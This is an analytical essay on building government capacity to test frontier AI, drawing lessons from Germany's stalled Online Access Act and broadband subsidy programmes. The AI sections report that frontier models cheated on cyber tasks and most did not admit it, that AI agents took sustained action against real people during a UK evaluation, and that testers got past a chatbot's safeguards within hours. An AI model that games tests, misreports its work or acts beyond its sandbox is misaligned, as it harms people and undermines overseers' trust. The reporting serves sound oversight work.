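# What stalled e-government and broadband programmes teach about building government capacity to test advanced AI

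## What must a government be able to do to test advanced AI?

Governments began testing advanced AI in 2023, when the United Kingdom and the United States each founded an institute to examine the most capable AI models for serious risks, such as help with cyberattacks. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries. Germany's institute opened on 31 August 2026. Many of the same governments have struggled for years with the more ordinary technical work of putting public services online and connecting homes to fast internet. Germany's Online Access Act of 2017 required public services to be available online by the end of 2022, but the country missed the deadline. Whether the weaknesses behind such failures will also hamper AI testing depends on what the testing requires of a government.

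A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model before its developer releases it to the public.

Monitoring after release is the longer job. It means testing models again once people are using them, and watching for ways around the safeguards and for abilities that the first round missed. Testers can miss abilities because a model's score depends partly on how much effort they put in. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. The model got further the more computing the testers allowed it, up to the limit they had set, and UK AISI's *Our evaluation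 of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* predicts further gains beyond that limit.

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do. A government can decide quickly to test advanced AI. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced UK AISI at a summit in November 2023. But a government needs state capacity to have staff three years later who can get useful results from an unfamiliar model in four days.

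### One evaluation from start to finish

On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published the results of a test of whether an AI model could break into a well-protected company network with no human help. The test, named Zero Energy, is a cyber range, meaning a mock computer network on which people or AI models can practise attacks without harming anyone.

The work began with access to a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, made by the American company OpenAI, which UK AISI tested from 10 to 13 November, as reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The model's cyber safeguards were off because the testers wanted to know what it can do, not how often it refuses. That matters because safeguards can fail. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star,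 describes a UK AISI team that got past the safeguards on OpenAI's then newest chatbot in about six hours. Testing without safeguards also means that the Zero Energy results don't describe what an ordinary user of the public model would get.

Preparing the task took far longer than using it. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with SpecterOps, a security firm. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, the builders had planted a weak path for models to find. This one had no such path, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), so a model that succeeded would have found a route the builders had not intended.

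Testers also need a baseline to compare a score with, usually the performance of a skilled human. For The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview faced in April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Testers can use that figure to judge how much expert labour an attacker could save with a model that completes the attack. But the figure is only an estimate, and the simulated network was an easy target. AISI noted that it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

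Next the testers connect the model to software tools, so that it can issue commands, read the results and try again, and let it run without intervening. They repeat the attempt several times because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, a tester who made only three attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no successes and reporting that the model couldn't do it.

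GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy. Constantin gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage per success; one run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's result is strong, but the sample is small, and at 95% confidence its true success rate could be as low as about 78%.

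Analysts start from those counts, but they also have to check how the model produced each result. A model may succeed through a trick that doesn't use the skill being tested, or fail because the task contains a mistake. In July, UK AISI reported that all five frontier models it had checked for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated. Most did not admit it when the testers asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). So somebody has to read what the model did. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes evaluators combing through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning. For Zero Energy, the analysts also compared their results with OpenAI's own assessment and concluded that the results supported the company's rating of both Astra models as "Critical", a threshold in its scheme for cyber risk.

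After testing, UK AISI shares the weaknesses it finds with the developer, which tries to fix them and reports back. It reports to ministers separately. On 29 November the institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. He read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*), and his office published the letter the same day (AI Security Institute, 2026). In one passage, the institute warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The passages Burnham read are about the general direction of AI and do not mention any specific test.

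The last step is a decision. Several were made here, but none was a government decision about whether, or on what terms, GPT-6.2 Astra should reach the public. OpenAI decided to launch the model, and did so about two weeks before UK AISI published its results. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), posted on 1 December, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences. Burnham proposed four principles for international talks, including that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk.

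### What a testing body needs

IFP says a testing body, meaning a government organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, must have a mandate, access and technical skill. The Zero Energy test points to three more needs: computing power with secure premises, money the body can spend quickly, and someone with a duty to consider its findings.

A mandate is the set of tasks and powers that a law or government decision gives to a public body, and it determines who is responsible for testing. OpenAI needs to know which part of the British state to give an unreleased model to, and the NCSC needs to know whose network designs to review. The US Commerce Department has named its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing commercial AI systems, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI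 National Security Testing*.

Model access covers which model a developer lets the tester use, when, for how long, and with or without its safeguards. Each of these terms affected the Zero Energy result. The same test on the older GPT-5.6 Sol would have suggested that well-protected networks were safe from AI models acting alone. The British arrangement is not unique, since NIST reports that developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or no safeguards. UK AISI relies on companies' goodwill because it has no legal power to make them share models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think its access has been under threat.

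Every step of testing needs skilled people, whether to build a realistic company network, get the best performance out of an unfamiliar model, or tell a real success from a trick. Some of the work also requires security vetting. For the common vetting levels, applicants usually need at least two years of recent residence in the UK, according to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Governments must compete for these people with the companies whose models they test.

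A government needs enough computing power to run tests in parallel when time is short. Twelve runs of median length, done one after another, would take more than seven days of running day and night. UK AISI did the testing in four days, so it must have run several attempts at once. A body without the machines to do that would have completed only a handful of runs in that time.

A government needs secure premises for testing advanced AI, because a security lapse at the testing body can interrupt tests just as a developer's refusal can. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber evaluation. The testers had given the agents internet access to mirror what an attacker would have. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, and by 1 October it had tightened internet access,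 started monitoring tests as they ran and reviewed how it designs them. It could then resume most of its work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The timing of funding matters more than the amount. The model usage for all 12 GPT-6.2 Astra runs probably cost around $2,000. The five months of building were the expensive part, and that work had to begin long before anyone knew which model would be tested. In IFP's plan for a fully equipped CAISI, computing likewise costs only 8% as much as staff and overheads.

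However, IFP seems wrong to assume that testers can use a set of evaluations for many years before a major update, with most of the engineering done at the start. That has not been the case in cyber testing. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the cyber capabilities of frontier models were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The first time the Zero Energy range was used, a model beat it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's chief executive. A testing body must then start on the next range at once, which is hard on a budget fixed a year or more in advance. The White House, for example, drew up its request for CAISI's 2027 funding before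 Mythos Preview was public.

Sixth, a government needs someone who must consider the findings. Burnham chose to read out the letter and act on it, but a less interested prime minister could have filed it away without acting. IFP's account of Washington in April suggests what happens when nobody has that duty. After more than a year of warnings that models were approaching the ability to carry out large cyberattacks, the White House formed a task force in the days after the release of Mythos Preview. Weeks later, the agency that defends American critical infrastructure still had no access to the model.

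### Four testing bodies

Four organisations come up repeatedly in the comparison with older digital programmes. A dash means that none of the named sources gives the figure.

| Body | Founded | Parent body | Latest staff | Latest budget | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Over 100 technical staff | £360 million, period not stated | None; cannot compel access |
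| CAISI (US) | 2023, as the AI Safety Institute | NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department | – | About $15 million for fiscal 2026 | Works through agreements with developers |
| AISI Deutschland | 31 August 2026 | Federal digital and interior ministries | – | – | None; not a regulator |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | – | – | Supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act |

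The British staff figure comes from the AI Security Institute's website. The Star, which is also the source for the £360 million, counts about 100 employees in total. Nobody says how many years the £360 million covers, so it can't be compared directly with CAISI's annual budget. The American figure comes from IFP, which adds a $10 million appropriation for 2026 to half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The request for 2027 is $27 million, close to the $26 million that IFP considers the minimum for a useful CAISI and far below the $84 million it estimates for everything the government has asked CAISI to do. CAISI had nevertheless completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models.

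In AISI Deutschland's first phase, two existing agencies do the work. The Federal Office for Information Security handles cybersecurity and the Federal Network Agency covers safety more broadly, according to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026). The EU AI Office is the only body in the table whose dealings with developers are backed by a binding law. In October, the UK's AI Security Institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

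### Three causes of failure, and whether they carry over

Three explanations recur in accounts of stalled e-government and broadband programmes. The first is fragmented mandates: several authorities are each responsible for part of the task, and none can make the others act. The second is rigid procurement, where public purchasing rules force officials to specify what they want long before they can know it, or make them wait too long to get it. The third is a shortage of people in government who can build the system, or at least judge what a supplier has built.

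Each of these three causes clearly corresponds to one of the six needs: the mandate, the money and the people. This makes the comparison plausible, but an auditor's finding that split responsibility delayed an online service doesn't show that it will also delay AI testing. That inference has to be checked against what has happened at the testing bodies themselves. One reason to doubt it is that an online service may have to work in thousands of town halls, while a testing body can fit into one building. Another is that two of the six needs, access to a private company's unreleased product and a reader with a duty to respond, have no clear counterpart among the three causes.

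UK AISI grew up inside a civil service with troubled digital projects of its own, yet Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge it highly effective, which suggests that the problems that stalled earlier programmes don't always recur. The institute may have avoided them because of how it was set up, as it says it has a unique structure within government that lets it operate like a startup. Or those problems may affect a team of a hundred specialists less than a national programme. The German and US governments need to copy the structure if the first explanation is right, but can worry less about it if the second is.

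## Why did Germany miss its deadline for putting public services online?

Germany's Online Access Act of 2017 (Onlinezugangsgesetz, OZG) required the federal government, the 16 states and the municipalities to put their services online by the end of 2022 and to link their web portals so that people could find every service in one place. In January 2026, three years after the deadline, only about one service in nine was available online across the whole country.

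The main difficulty was getting authorities to adopt the software, not building it. The federal government paid for more than 300 online services, and most of them were running in at least one place by mid-2024. But hundreds or thousands of other authorities then had to adopt each one, and nobody could make them do it.

### What the law required

Officials first had to decide what counted as a service. They sorted applications, permits and registrations into 575 bundles, a number that has since risen to 577. The bundle for parental allowance contains one service, the one for starting a craft business contains 32, and some contain hundreds. *Behörden-Digimeter 2026*, a German Economic Institute study by Büchel, Gruben and Röhl (2026), puts the total at 7,509 services in January 2026. Baden-Württemberg's audit court, the Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg, puts the original number at over 6,000.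 *Umsetzung des Onlinezugangsgesetzes* (2026), a report by Saxony's audit court, the Sächsischer Rechnungshof, puts it at about 2,000. The catalogue changes whenever the law does, which may explain some of the difference, but it is hard to plan without an agreed total.

They also settled on a scale to define what counted as online. At level 1, a website describes the service and offers a form to print. At level 2, people can apply online but may still have to send some of their evidence another way. At level 3, the whole transaction happens online, including the evidence. A service must reach at least this level to satisfy the law. At level 4, the authority fetches data it already holds instead of asking for it again. Büchel and colleagues found only one service at level 4, a simple enquiry to the register of residents.

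Officials could leave a service out only if putting it online was physically or legally impossible, or far too expensive for the demand. The programme's final report, IT-Planungsrat's *Abschlussbericht zum Digitalisierungsprogramm OZG Föderal* (2025), gives the example of a permit to run a new cable car in Berlin. The IT-Planungsrat is the council through which the federal and state governments jointly steer public IT.

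### Who had to do the work

The federal government is directly responsible for only about a quarter of the services. Germany's roughly 11,000 municipalities carry out about 70%. Federal law may set the rules for a driving licence or a housing benefit, but a town or district office usually handles the application.

The federal government and the states divided the work on their common services into 14 themes, such as family or building, each led jointly by a federal ministry and a state. The interior ministry coordinated the programme with FITKO, a small agency that the federal government and the states run together. Most projects began building software only after workshops that ran until spring 2018 and planning that lasted until early 2020. In June 2020 the federal government put €3 billion for the OZG into its pandemic stimulus package, about half of it for the joint programme, but ministries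 and states signed the agreements for individual projects only in 2021 and 2022. Many projects therefore got their stimulus money in the last two years of a five-year deadline.

### How one-for-all was meant to work

The programme's main idea was that one state would build an online service and the others would reuse it, a principle called "one for all" (Einer für Alle, EfA). Otherwise, 16 states or thousands of municipalities might each have built their own form for the same application.

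The work starts with a design. For the most important services, officials, lawyers, designers and past applicants met in "digitalisation labs" to produce a clickable prototype. The lead state then builds a working version and puts it into use in at least one place. It keeps running the service centrally and usually lists it on an online marketplace, where other states can sign a contract to use it. Finally, each local authority in those states connects the service to the software its staff use to process applications.

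Only that last step needs more than a few organisations, and it can involve thousands. Hamburg's service for registering a change of address, for example, has to connect to more than 4,000 registration offices. The service itself is very good, since it replaces the office visit entirely and, according to IT-Planungsrat, cuts staff processing time by more than 90%.

A project counted as complete when its service was in use in at least nine states, including the lead state that built it, and reached half of the authorities or half of the population in each. The lead state had therefore agreed to a target that depended on eight other states and their municipalities.

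### Where reuse broke down

The delays often began with the software municipalities already used. *Einmal für Alle!* (2025), the state of Hesse's feasibility study, describes German public IT as three loosely connected layers: websites with information, online application forms, and the specialist programs in which staff handle cases. Many of these programs are decades old, come from a handful of suppliers and lack standard interfaces. A one-for-all service adds a new online form but leaves the specialist programs unchanged. Since every municipality has its own versions and security set-up, someone has to fit, test and maintain the connection separately in each one.

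State governments gave similar reasons when federal auditors asked why they had not adopted services, according to heise's *Federal Audit Office* (2024), an article on an unpublished audit. Some said they could not integrate the services or that the data formats did not match. Others said they already had a competing product from their own IT provider or saw too little local demand.

Shared components came late as well. In early 2017 the federal government decided to build a single user account for people to identify themselves to any authority. A version that met the law's requirements was not available until summer 2021, and by then federal agencies, states and municipalities had built their own accounts, according to the Federal Audit Office's *Verwaltungsdigitalisierung* (2025). A central chatbot took from January 2018 to January 2025. Project teams could not wait for such components,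 so they built their services without them and later put a great deal of effort into adding them.

Running costs deterred municipalities from putting services online. Hesse's study estimates that for every euro a municipality pays towards developing an online service, it pays another 25 for operation, specialist software and connections before the whole process is digital. That figure probably overstates the added cost of offering a service online, because a town needs its specialist software either way. The study also argues for replacing the present arrangement with a single national application platform. Still, its conclusion that a town with a tight budget could rationally decline to offer a service online is convincing, especially as states and municipalities often had to negotiate who would pay for each service separately.

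Disputes over liability also caused delays. When a town uses a service that another state runs, someone must be legally responsible for the applicants' personal data. Until 2024, state laws differed on who that was, which led to long negotiations and sometimes prevented reuse altogether.

Some states expressed interest in a service but never signed a contract. Where a state did sign, its local authorities could still refuse to connect, and some did.

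Hesse's driving licence service shows how little a lead state could do about this. The service met its design goals, and demand was clear, with about two million applications a year and some 42 million old licences to exchange by 2033. Hesse's economics ministry presented it to licensing offices at four events around the country. The events were full, but adoption did not jump as hoped. Hesse and the federal transport ministry could only inform and persuade, because states and municipalities had no duty to reuse anything and faced no legal consequences for delay.

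The federal government could not simply order them to, either. Büchel and colleagues suggest that fixed requirements might have counted as interference in areas that the constitution reserves for states and municipalities. Requirements without funding would also have left the towns to pay.

### How far the programme got

Official and critical accounts of the OZG can differ widely, mostly because they count different things. The IT-Planungsrat's *Monitoring Digitalisierungsprogramm Föderal* (2024), for instance, reports that other states could immediately reuse about 80% of the one-for-all services. Three months earlier, auditors had found that 5% were in use as widely as planned.

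| Date | What the figure counts | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | One-for-all services online in at least nine states and available to at least half of their population | 14 of 306 (5%) | heise |
| October 2024 | One-for-all services that other states could reuse at once | About 80% | IT-Planungsrat |
| January 2026 | Bundles with at least one service online across a whole state, in the best state | 291 of 577 | Büchel and colleagues |
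| January 2026 | Single services online across all of Germany | 823 of 7,509 (11%) | Büchel and colleagues |

The figures for July and October 2024 are compatible, since a service can be offered to everyone but used almost nowhere. The auditors wrote that the other 95% of services were mostly used in only one state or municipality, or were even "investment ruins". The term "investment ruins" fits only a minority, as 264 of the 306 services were online somewhere.

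The figure of 291 bundles overstates the states' progress, because a bundle counts as online once one of its services reaches level 2. A state could claim the bundle for craft businesses by putting just one of its 32 services online. The count of individual services is more informative, though it also includes services from level 2 up. Of the 823 services available nationwide, states and municipalities are responsible for only 18, and the federal government is responsible for the rest.

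The availability of online services varies greatly from place to place. In North Rhine-Westphalia, 43% of services are online in at least one municipality and 21% across the state. In Saarland, 85% are not online anywhere. The builder's skill doesn't explain such differences, since availability also varies for services developed under the same state's lead. Bremen led the work on both parental allowance applications and a bundle of services for craft businesses. Parents can apply online almost everywhere in Germany, except in parts of Lower Saxony and most of Brandenburg. About 90% of the craft business services are online in Bremen and six other states, but only a third are in North Rhine-Westphalia, and none are in Hesse or Saxony-Anhalt.

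Counting authorities can also understate how many people a service reaches. At the end of 2024, only 21.5% of the registration offices due to connect to Hamburg's change-of-address service had done so, but they served about 40 million people. The count can overstate progress when few of the people who could use a service actually do. According to Hesse's study, about 85% of users give up on an application when they have to identify themselves with the federal user account, a problem that connecting every town hall would not have fixed.

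### What it cost

According to the Federal Audit Office, the federal government budgeted €3.5 billion for the OZG between 2018 and 2023 and spent about €2.3 billion. Heise reports that €828 million of that went to the states, which used it mainly to build one-for-all services. The auditors complained that the interior ministry released money without first establishing that the services were worth building, which would have meant asking other states and municipalities whether they needed them. The ministry rejected the criticism, saying it had considered value for money and given the states models for checking it. It also said it would look into reclaiming funds for services that were not adopted elsewhere.

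Total spending is unknown. Federal ministries could also use their own budgets for the OZG, and since 2024 there has been no central federal budget for new OZG projects, so even the federal share is no longer visible. Hesse's study found no valid estimate of state and municipal spending. Only partial figures are available. Hesse planned to spend €23 million on the OZG in 2025, and Baden-Württemberg had an OZG reserve of €80 million in its 2023 budget. Without a total, nobody can say whether one-for-all saved money compared with each state building its own services.

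### What helped and what hindered

In the programme's final report, IT-Planungsrat concedes that the programme did not fully meet its goals. It calls the aim of digitising everything both the programme's greatest hurdle and a factor in its success, because it forced authorities to build new structures. It credits central funding with spreading the one-for-all principle, and the 14 themes with making cooperation between federal ministries and states routine. Shared components helped once they existed, as did concentrating on a few important services, although states and municipalities then gave many other services lower priority.

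That concentration is also the best available test of what was holding reuse back. In 2022, a first attempt to roll out 35 priority services by the end of the year failed. In spring 2023 the federal government and the states chose 16 "focus services", such as change of address and housing benefit. They completed one that year, a one-off energy payment to students. For the other 15, the head of the federal chancellery chaired progress meetings every four to six weeks. In 2024 the IT-Planungsrat paid the services' full running costs for the year and put €9.6 million into rollout teams in the states. Lawyers drafted standard contracts, and developers built interfaces to the main specialist programs.

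The goal was to cover the whole country by the end of 2024. By then, 18% of the authorities due to connect had done so. Even with political attention, money, standard contracts and working interfaces, voluntary reuse was far too slow for the deadlines that politicians set. However, much of the help came only in 2024, and the new data protection rules only in July of that year. According to the final report, connections also sped up once a state had set up and staffed its own rollout team, so the result doesn't show that voluntary reuse can never work.

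The final report also describes the other two suspected causes of failure, rigid procurement and skills shortages. Annual budgets did not suit software projects, where teams learn as they go, and payment depended on milestones that teams could not plan in detail years ahead. Teams had to keep reworking their plans to fit the payment scheme. This was a problem with funding rules more than with purchasing, but the effect was similar. Skilled staff were scarce and often worked on several projects at once, which caused overload and delay. The report does not quantify either problem, so it is hard to say how much of the delay they explain.

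The record of the federal government's own services suggests that Germany would have missed the deadline even if a single level of government had been responsible for all services. Federal authorities can put their services online without a municipality's consent, yet only 36% of those services had reached level 3 by January 2026, three years after the deadline. The figure for state and municipal services was 14%, which includes services that may be online in only one town. The division of work between levels may explain some of this gap, but so may differences in how complex the services are.

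Germany missed the deadline partly because responsibility was also split within each level of government. The Federal Audit Office reported in 2025 that only 24 of 200 federal authorities had put their services on the common federal portal. Many had built their own versions of the same tools. In Saxony, which ranked second to last among the states in December 2025, the state chancellery was in charge of the OZG. Yet when the state's audit office asked ministries about the services listed under their names, many replied that the services were not theirs. The state's tracking tool had assigned child benefit, a federal payment, to the state finance ministry. Several ministries told the auditors that they wanted clearer central instructions. The chancellery blamed the errors mainly on the constantly changing catalogue and said it was considering managing the programme centrally.

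### Has Germany fixed the problem?

Parliament amended the law in July 2024 through the *Gesetz zur Änderung des Onlinezugangsgesetzes sowie weiterer Vorschriften zur Digitalisierung der Verwaltung* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2024). The amendment settled who is responsible for personal data when one state uses another's service. It also gave federal authorities until the end of 2029 to handle their most important services digitally from application to decision. Baden-Württemberg's auditors note that officials are now to treat online access as a continuous process. The NKR, the council that checks the practical effects of draft laws, had criticised the draft for weak deadlines and for lacking a stated way to judge its success. The largest gap also remained, as the final report in April 2025 still found no duty on states or municipalities to reuse a service.

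In May 2025 a new federal government created a ministry for digital affairs and state modernisation, which now also shares responsibility for AISI Deutschland. The chancellor gave it the authority to approve or block other federal ministries' major IT spending, a power that no earlier digital programme had. This is meant to stop ministries from building the same thing twice and to make them follow common standards. Defence, the foreign intelligence service, police and security work under the interior ministry, and the tax administration are exempt.

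The ministry first used the power on the 2027 budget. Other ministries had to submit their IT projects by 22 April 2026, and the digital ministry could then approve a project, refuse it or attach conditions. If it had not refused by 20 May, 28 days later, the project counted as approved. Ministries submitted more than 3,400 projects worth roughly €7.1 billion, and the power covered 3,081 of them. To review all 3,081 in time, officials would have had to average 110 a day, including weekends.

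The Bundesrechnungshof's *Verwaltungsdigitalisierung* (2026) reports that, by its own provisional figures, the ministry approved 2,905 projects outright, approved 157 with conditions or advice, and refused 19. The ministry could not say how many of the 2,905 had passed unexamined because the deadline for reviewing them ran out. Its criteria required information that the reporting software did not collect, so officials often could not tell whether a project met the criteria. In those cases they attached conditions instead of blocking the project.

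The 157 projects with conditions or advice account for about €920 million, but there is no settled way to enforce those conditions. The auditors expect the money to appear in the 2027 budget with no block on spending it, so a ministry could ignore the conditions and still spend it. The digital ministry could check multi-year projects again in the next budget round, but by then the other ministry may have signed contracts, which would make a refusal unlikely.

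The digital ministry replied that it had never planned to review every project in 28 days. In its view, the power applies before, during and after the budget process, so it can still impose conditions on a project already under way or refuse it. It had deliberately defined major spending broadly to get an overview of federal IT, and had concentrated its checks on a few priority areas. It will follow up on conditions in regular talks with the other ministries and wants to use AI to speed up the reviews.

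This is partly persuasive. The federal government had long been unable to see which agencies were duplicating each other's work, so a list of 3,400 projects is a gain. But the auditors doubt that the ministry is allowed to impose conditions after the budget process ends, since the agreement behind the power does not provide for it and ministries need to rely on money already granted. They also point out that talks are not binding. Refusals were at 0.6% and an unknown number of approvals were granted by default, so the first round is little evidence of whether the power can stop a bad project.

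The power covers only federal spending, so it could prevent another set of competing federal chatbots, but it would not have connected any town hall to Hesse's driving licence service.

The plan for the rest of the country is the Deutschland-Stack, a common technical platform whose first version is due in early 2028. It is meant to supply ready-made parts, such as identification, payment and data exchange, that federal, state and local authorities can use to build their online services. The digital ministry has asked the IT-Planungsrat to vote on some of these parts so that the states will have to use them. That goes further than one-for-all, which left the choice to each state.

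The Stack already has some of the old problems, though. By February 2026 the ministry had drafted 128 standards and technologies for it. In March the IT-Planungsrat adopted 49, some of which were not on the ministry's list, and left more than 30 further specifications open. The ministry's website shows all 128 without marking which are binding, so companies and states cannot tell from it which standards to follow. The IT-Planungsrat also chose several existing products for the Stack before anyone had checked whether they met its standards. At a workshop in April, the ministry found that the products would need changes that their schedules left no time for.

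The ministry answers that it is building the Stack step by step, and that a complete list of standards would make no sense when technology changes so fast. It has promised a binding schedule and a plan for adapting the existing products. The Federal Audit Office accepts that standards will change but wants the open ones settled soon, because late changes cost more. It also criticises the ministry for vague targets and a late project-monitoring tool. Municipalities point out that even if the states must use the Stack, someone still has to connect it to the specialist software in each town hall and pay for the work.

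## Why did broadband programmes stall when the money was available?

Lack of money explains part of the delay to Germany's online services, since many towns had to cover the running costs themselves. It explains much less of the delay to broadband. Since 2015 the German federal government has offered €21.7 billion to bring fast internet to places where companies would not build on their own, yet by early 2026 it had paid bills worth only about €7 billion. The US Congress set aside $42.45 billion for the same purpose in 2021. Five years later, most states had only just started building or were about to.

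### From a budget vote to a connected home

Officials first use data from internet companies to map which addresses the companies serve and at what speed, then let local authorities and rival companies challenge errors. Next they ask companies where they plan to build without a subsidy, because subsidising those areas would waste public money. Germany's early grants were only for areas where officials expected no private network within three years.

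A local authority, or in the United States a state, then applies for a grant, and a higher level of government has to approve its plan. In the European Union the plan must also comply with state-aid rules, which restrict subsidies that could distort competition. Companies bid for the work in a tender, and the winner gets permits to dig up roads or cross protected land, builds the network and sends in its invoices. The order varies a little. Germany approves a provisional sum before the tender, while in the American programme states choose their companies before seeking final approval.

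Few of these steps can overlap. Officials can't hold a tender until they know which addresses it covers, and a company can't apply for most permits until it has won the contract and planned a route. A delay at one step therefore pushes back everything after it. Suppose an imaginary rural district has a sensible plan and slips a little at every step:

| Step | Planned months | Months late | Months since the start |
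|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Checking private plans | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Application | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Approval | 3 | 3 | 22 |
| Tender and contract | 9 | 3 | 34 |
| Permits | 6 | 3 | 43 |
| Construction | 18 | 4 | 65 |
| Final checks and payment | 3 | 2 | 70 |

No step is more than four months late, but the district finishes after 70 months instead of 51. If the government pays only for finished networks, it will record no construction spending for more than five years.

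A programme can be more likely than not to finish late even when each step is well managed. If each of the eight steps has a 90% chance of finishing on time, and the steps don't affect each other, the chance that all eight finish on time is about 43% (0.9⁸).

Repeating a step delays a project far more than doing it slowly once. If ministers changed the grant rules just after the district signed its contract, and the district had to repeat approval and tender at the same pace, it would lose another 18 months. By the time construction began, the map would be more than four years old, and companies would probably have connected some of its addresses without a subsidy.

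### Germany: billions committed, much less paid

When the German programme began in late 2015, the transport ministry (BMVI) ran it and expected quick results. The ministry gave the first 31 municipalities and districts up to €50,000 each to plan a project and write an application, and offered up to €15 million each for construction in a second step. The minister, Alexander Dobrindt, said the programme's €2.7 billion would eliminate unserved areas by 2018.

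The government kept adding money. By the end of 2023 it had made about €17 billion available, according to an answer to a parliamentary question published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament. Payments grew much more slowly:

| Projects | Approved or committed | Paid or settled | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All since 2015, as of late 2020 | €7.7 billion | €854 million | 11% | Deutscher Bundestag (2020) |
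| Those under the rules in force since April 2021, as of end of 2024 | €8.4 billion | €91 million | 1% | Deutscher Bundestag's *Stand der Breitbandförderung 2025* (2025) |
| All since 2015, as of early 2026 | €19.5 billion | about €7 billion | 36% | heise online's *Federal government allocates another billion for fiber optic expansion* |

By late 2020, planning money had also moved faster than construction money. The government had paid out 53% of the money it had approved for consultants (about €73 million of €137 million), compared with about 10% for everything else. Consultants work early in the sequence, whereas a construction grant can be paid only after nearly all the steps are done.

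The 1% figure is weak evidence of a stall, even though it looks the worst. Heise online's *Gigabit funding* explains that the federal government pays only after construction is complete and the invoices have arrived, so a half-built network may not have cost it anything yet. Sven Knapp of Breko, an association of broadband companies, says in the same article that subsidised projects take seven years on average. At that pace, a project approved in spring 2021 would finish in 2028. Seven years is still a poor result for a programme that promised full coverage within about three.

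About €12.5 billion of commitments were still unsettled in early 2026. The government settled €1.4 billion in 2025, and at that rate it would need another nine years to settle the rest. Applicants have also handed back about €1 billion that the government had committed to them.

The application process was itself unreliable. The government stopped accepting applications on 17 October 2022, after demand had far exceeded the available funds, and did not publish new rules until 3 April 2023. Between April 2021 and the end of 2024, applicants withdrew 774 applications worth €3.5 billion. Some may have withdrawn because a company had decided to build without a subsidy. But the government doesn't count the addresses that leave its programme for that reason, so it can't tell how much of the €3.5 billion represents savings rather than failures.

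None of these figures break the seven years down by step. A smaller federal programme for mobile phone masts gives a better idea of which steps can take up the time, because auditors followed its projects individually. According to the Bundesrechnungshof's *Umsetzung der Mobilfunkförderung* (2026), the programme began in June 2021 and approved 267 masts by the end of 2024, at a cost of over €300 million. A state-owned company found the sites, signed preliminary contracts with landowners and network operators, and prepared the applications for building permits. Even so, only five masts were in operation at the end of May 2026. Another 37 were complete or under construction, and construction of the other 225 had not begun.

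Each grant was supposed to lapse if the mast was not built and connected within 14 months. No project met that deadline. The state company granted an extension in every case and issued more than 500 amended grant decisions. The grant recipients caused some of the delay. In 176 cases they took more than six months to apply for a building permit, and in 55 of those cases they took more than a year.

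Germany nearly reached its 4G coverage targets anyway, because operators expanded faster than expected without subsidies. The government wanted to cover 97.5% of the country's area and 99.95% of its households by 2025. In October 2025, when three subsidised masts were running, coverage was 97.71% of the area and 99.93% of households.

Fixed broadband has also depended mainly on private companies. Fibre was available to half of German households by June 2026, according to digital ministry figures in the inFranken article *Digitalministerium*. But many of the newer lines end at the kerb, a few metres short of the home, and in November parliament was still debating how to close that gap, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Die schwierigen letzten Meter*. The federal programme pays only for lines that reach the building, which makes each connection more useful but probably slower to finish.

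The government has started to adjust by allowing a shorter planning phase before applications in its 2026 funding round and cutting the annual broadband budget from €2.9 billion to €2.3 billion. In 2024 it spent only two-thirds of its digital infrastructure budget, according to the Bundesrechnungshof's *Information über den beabsichtigten Einzelplan 24* (2025).

### The United States: five years of plans and approvals

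Congress authorised the American programme, Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD), in November 2021. The law tied each state's share of the funding to a new national map of unserved addresses, so the government could not announce the shares until June 2023. States then wrote plans, ran their own challenges to the map and began choosing companies.

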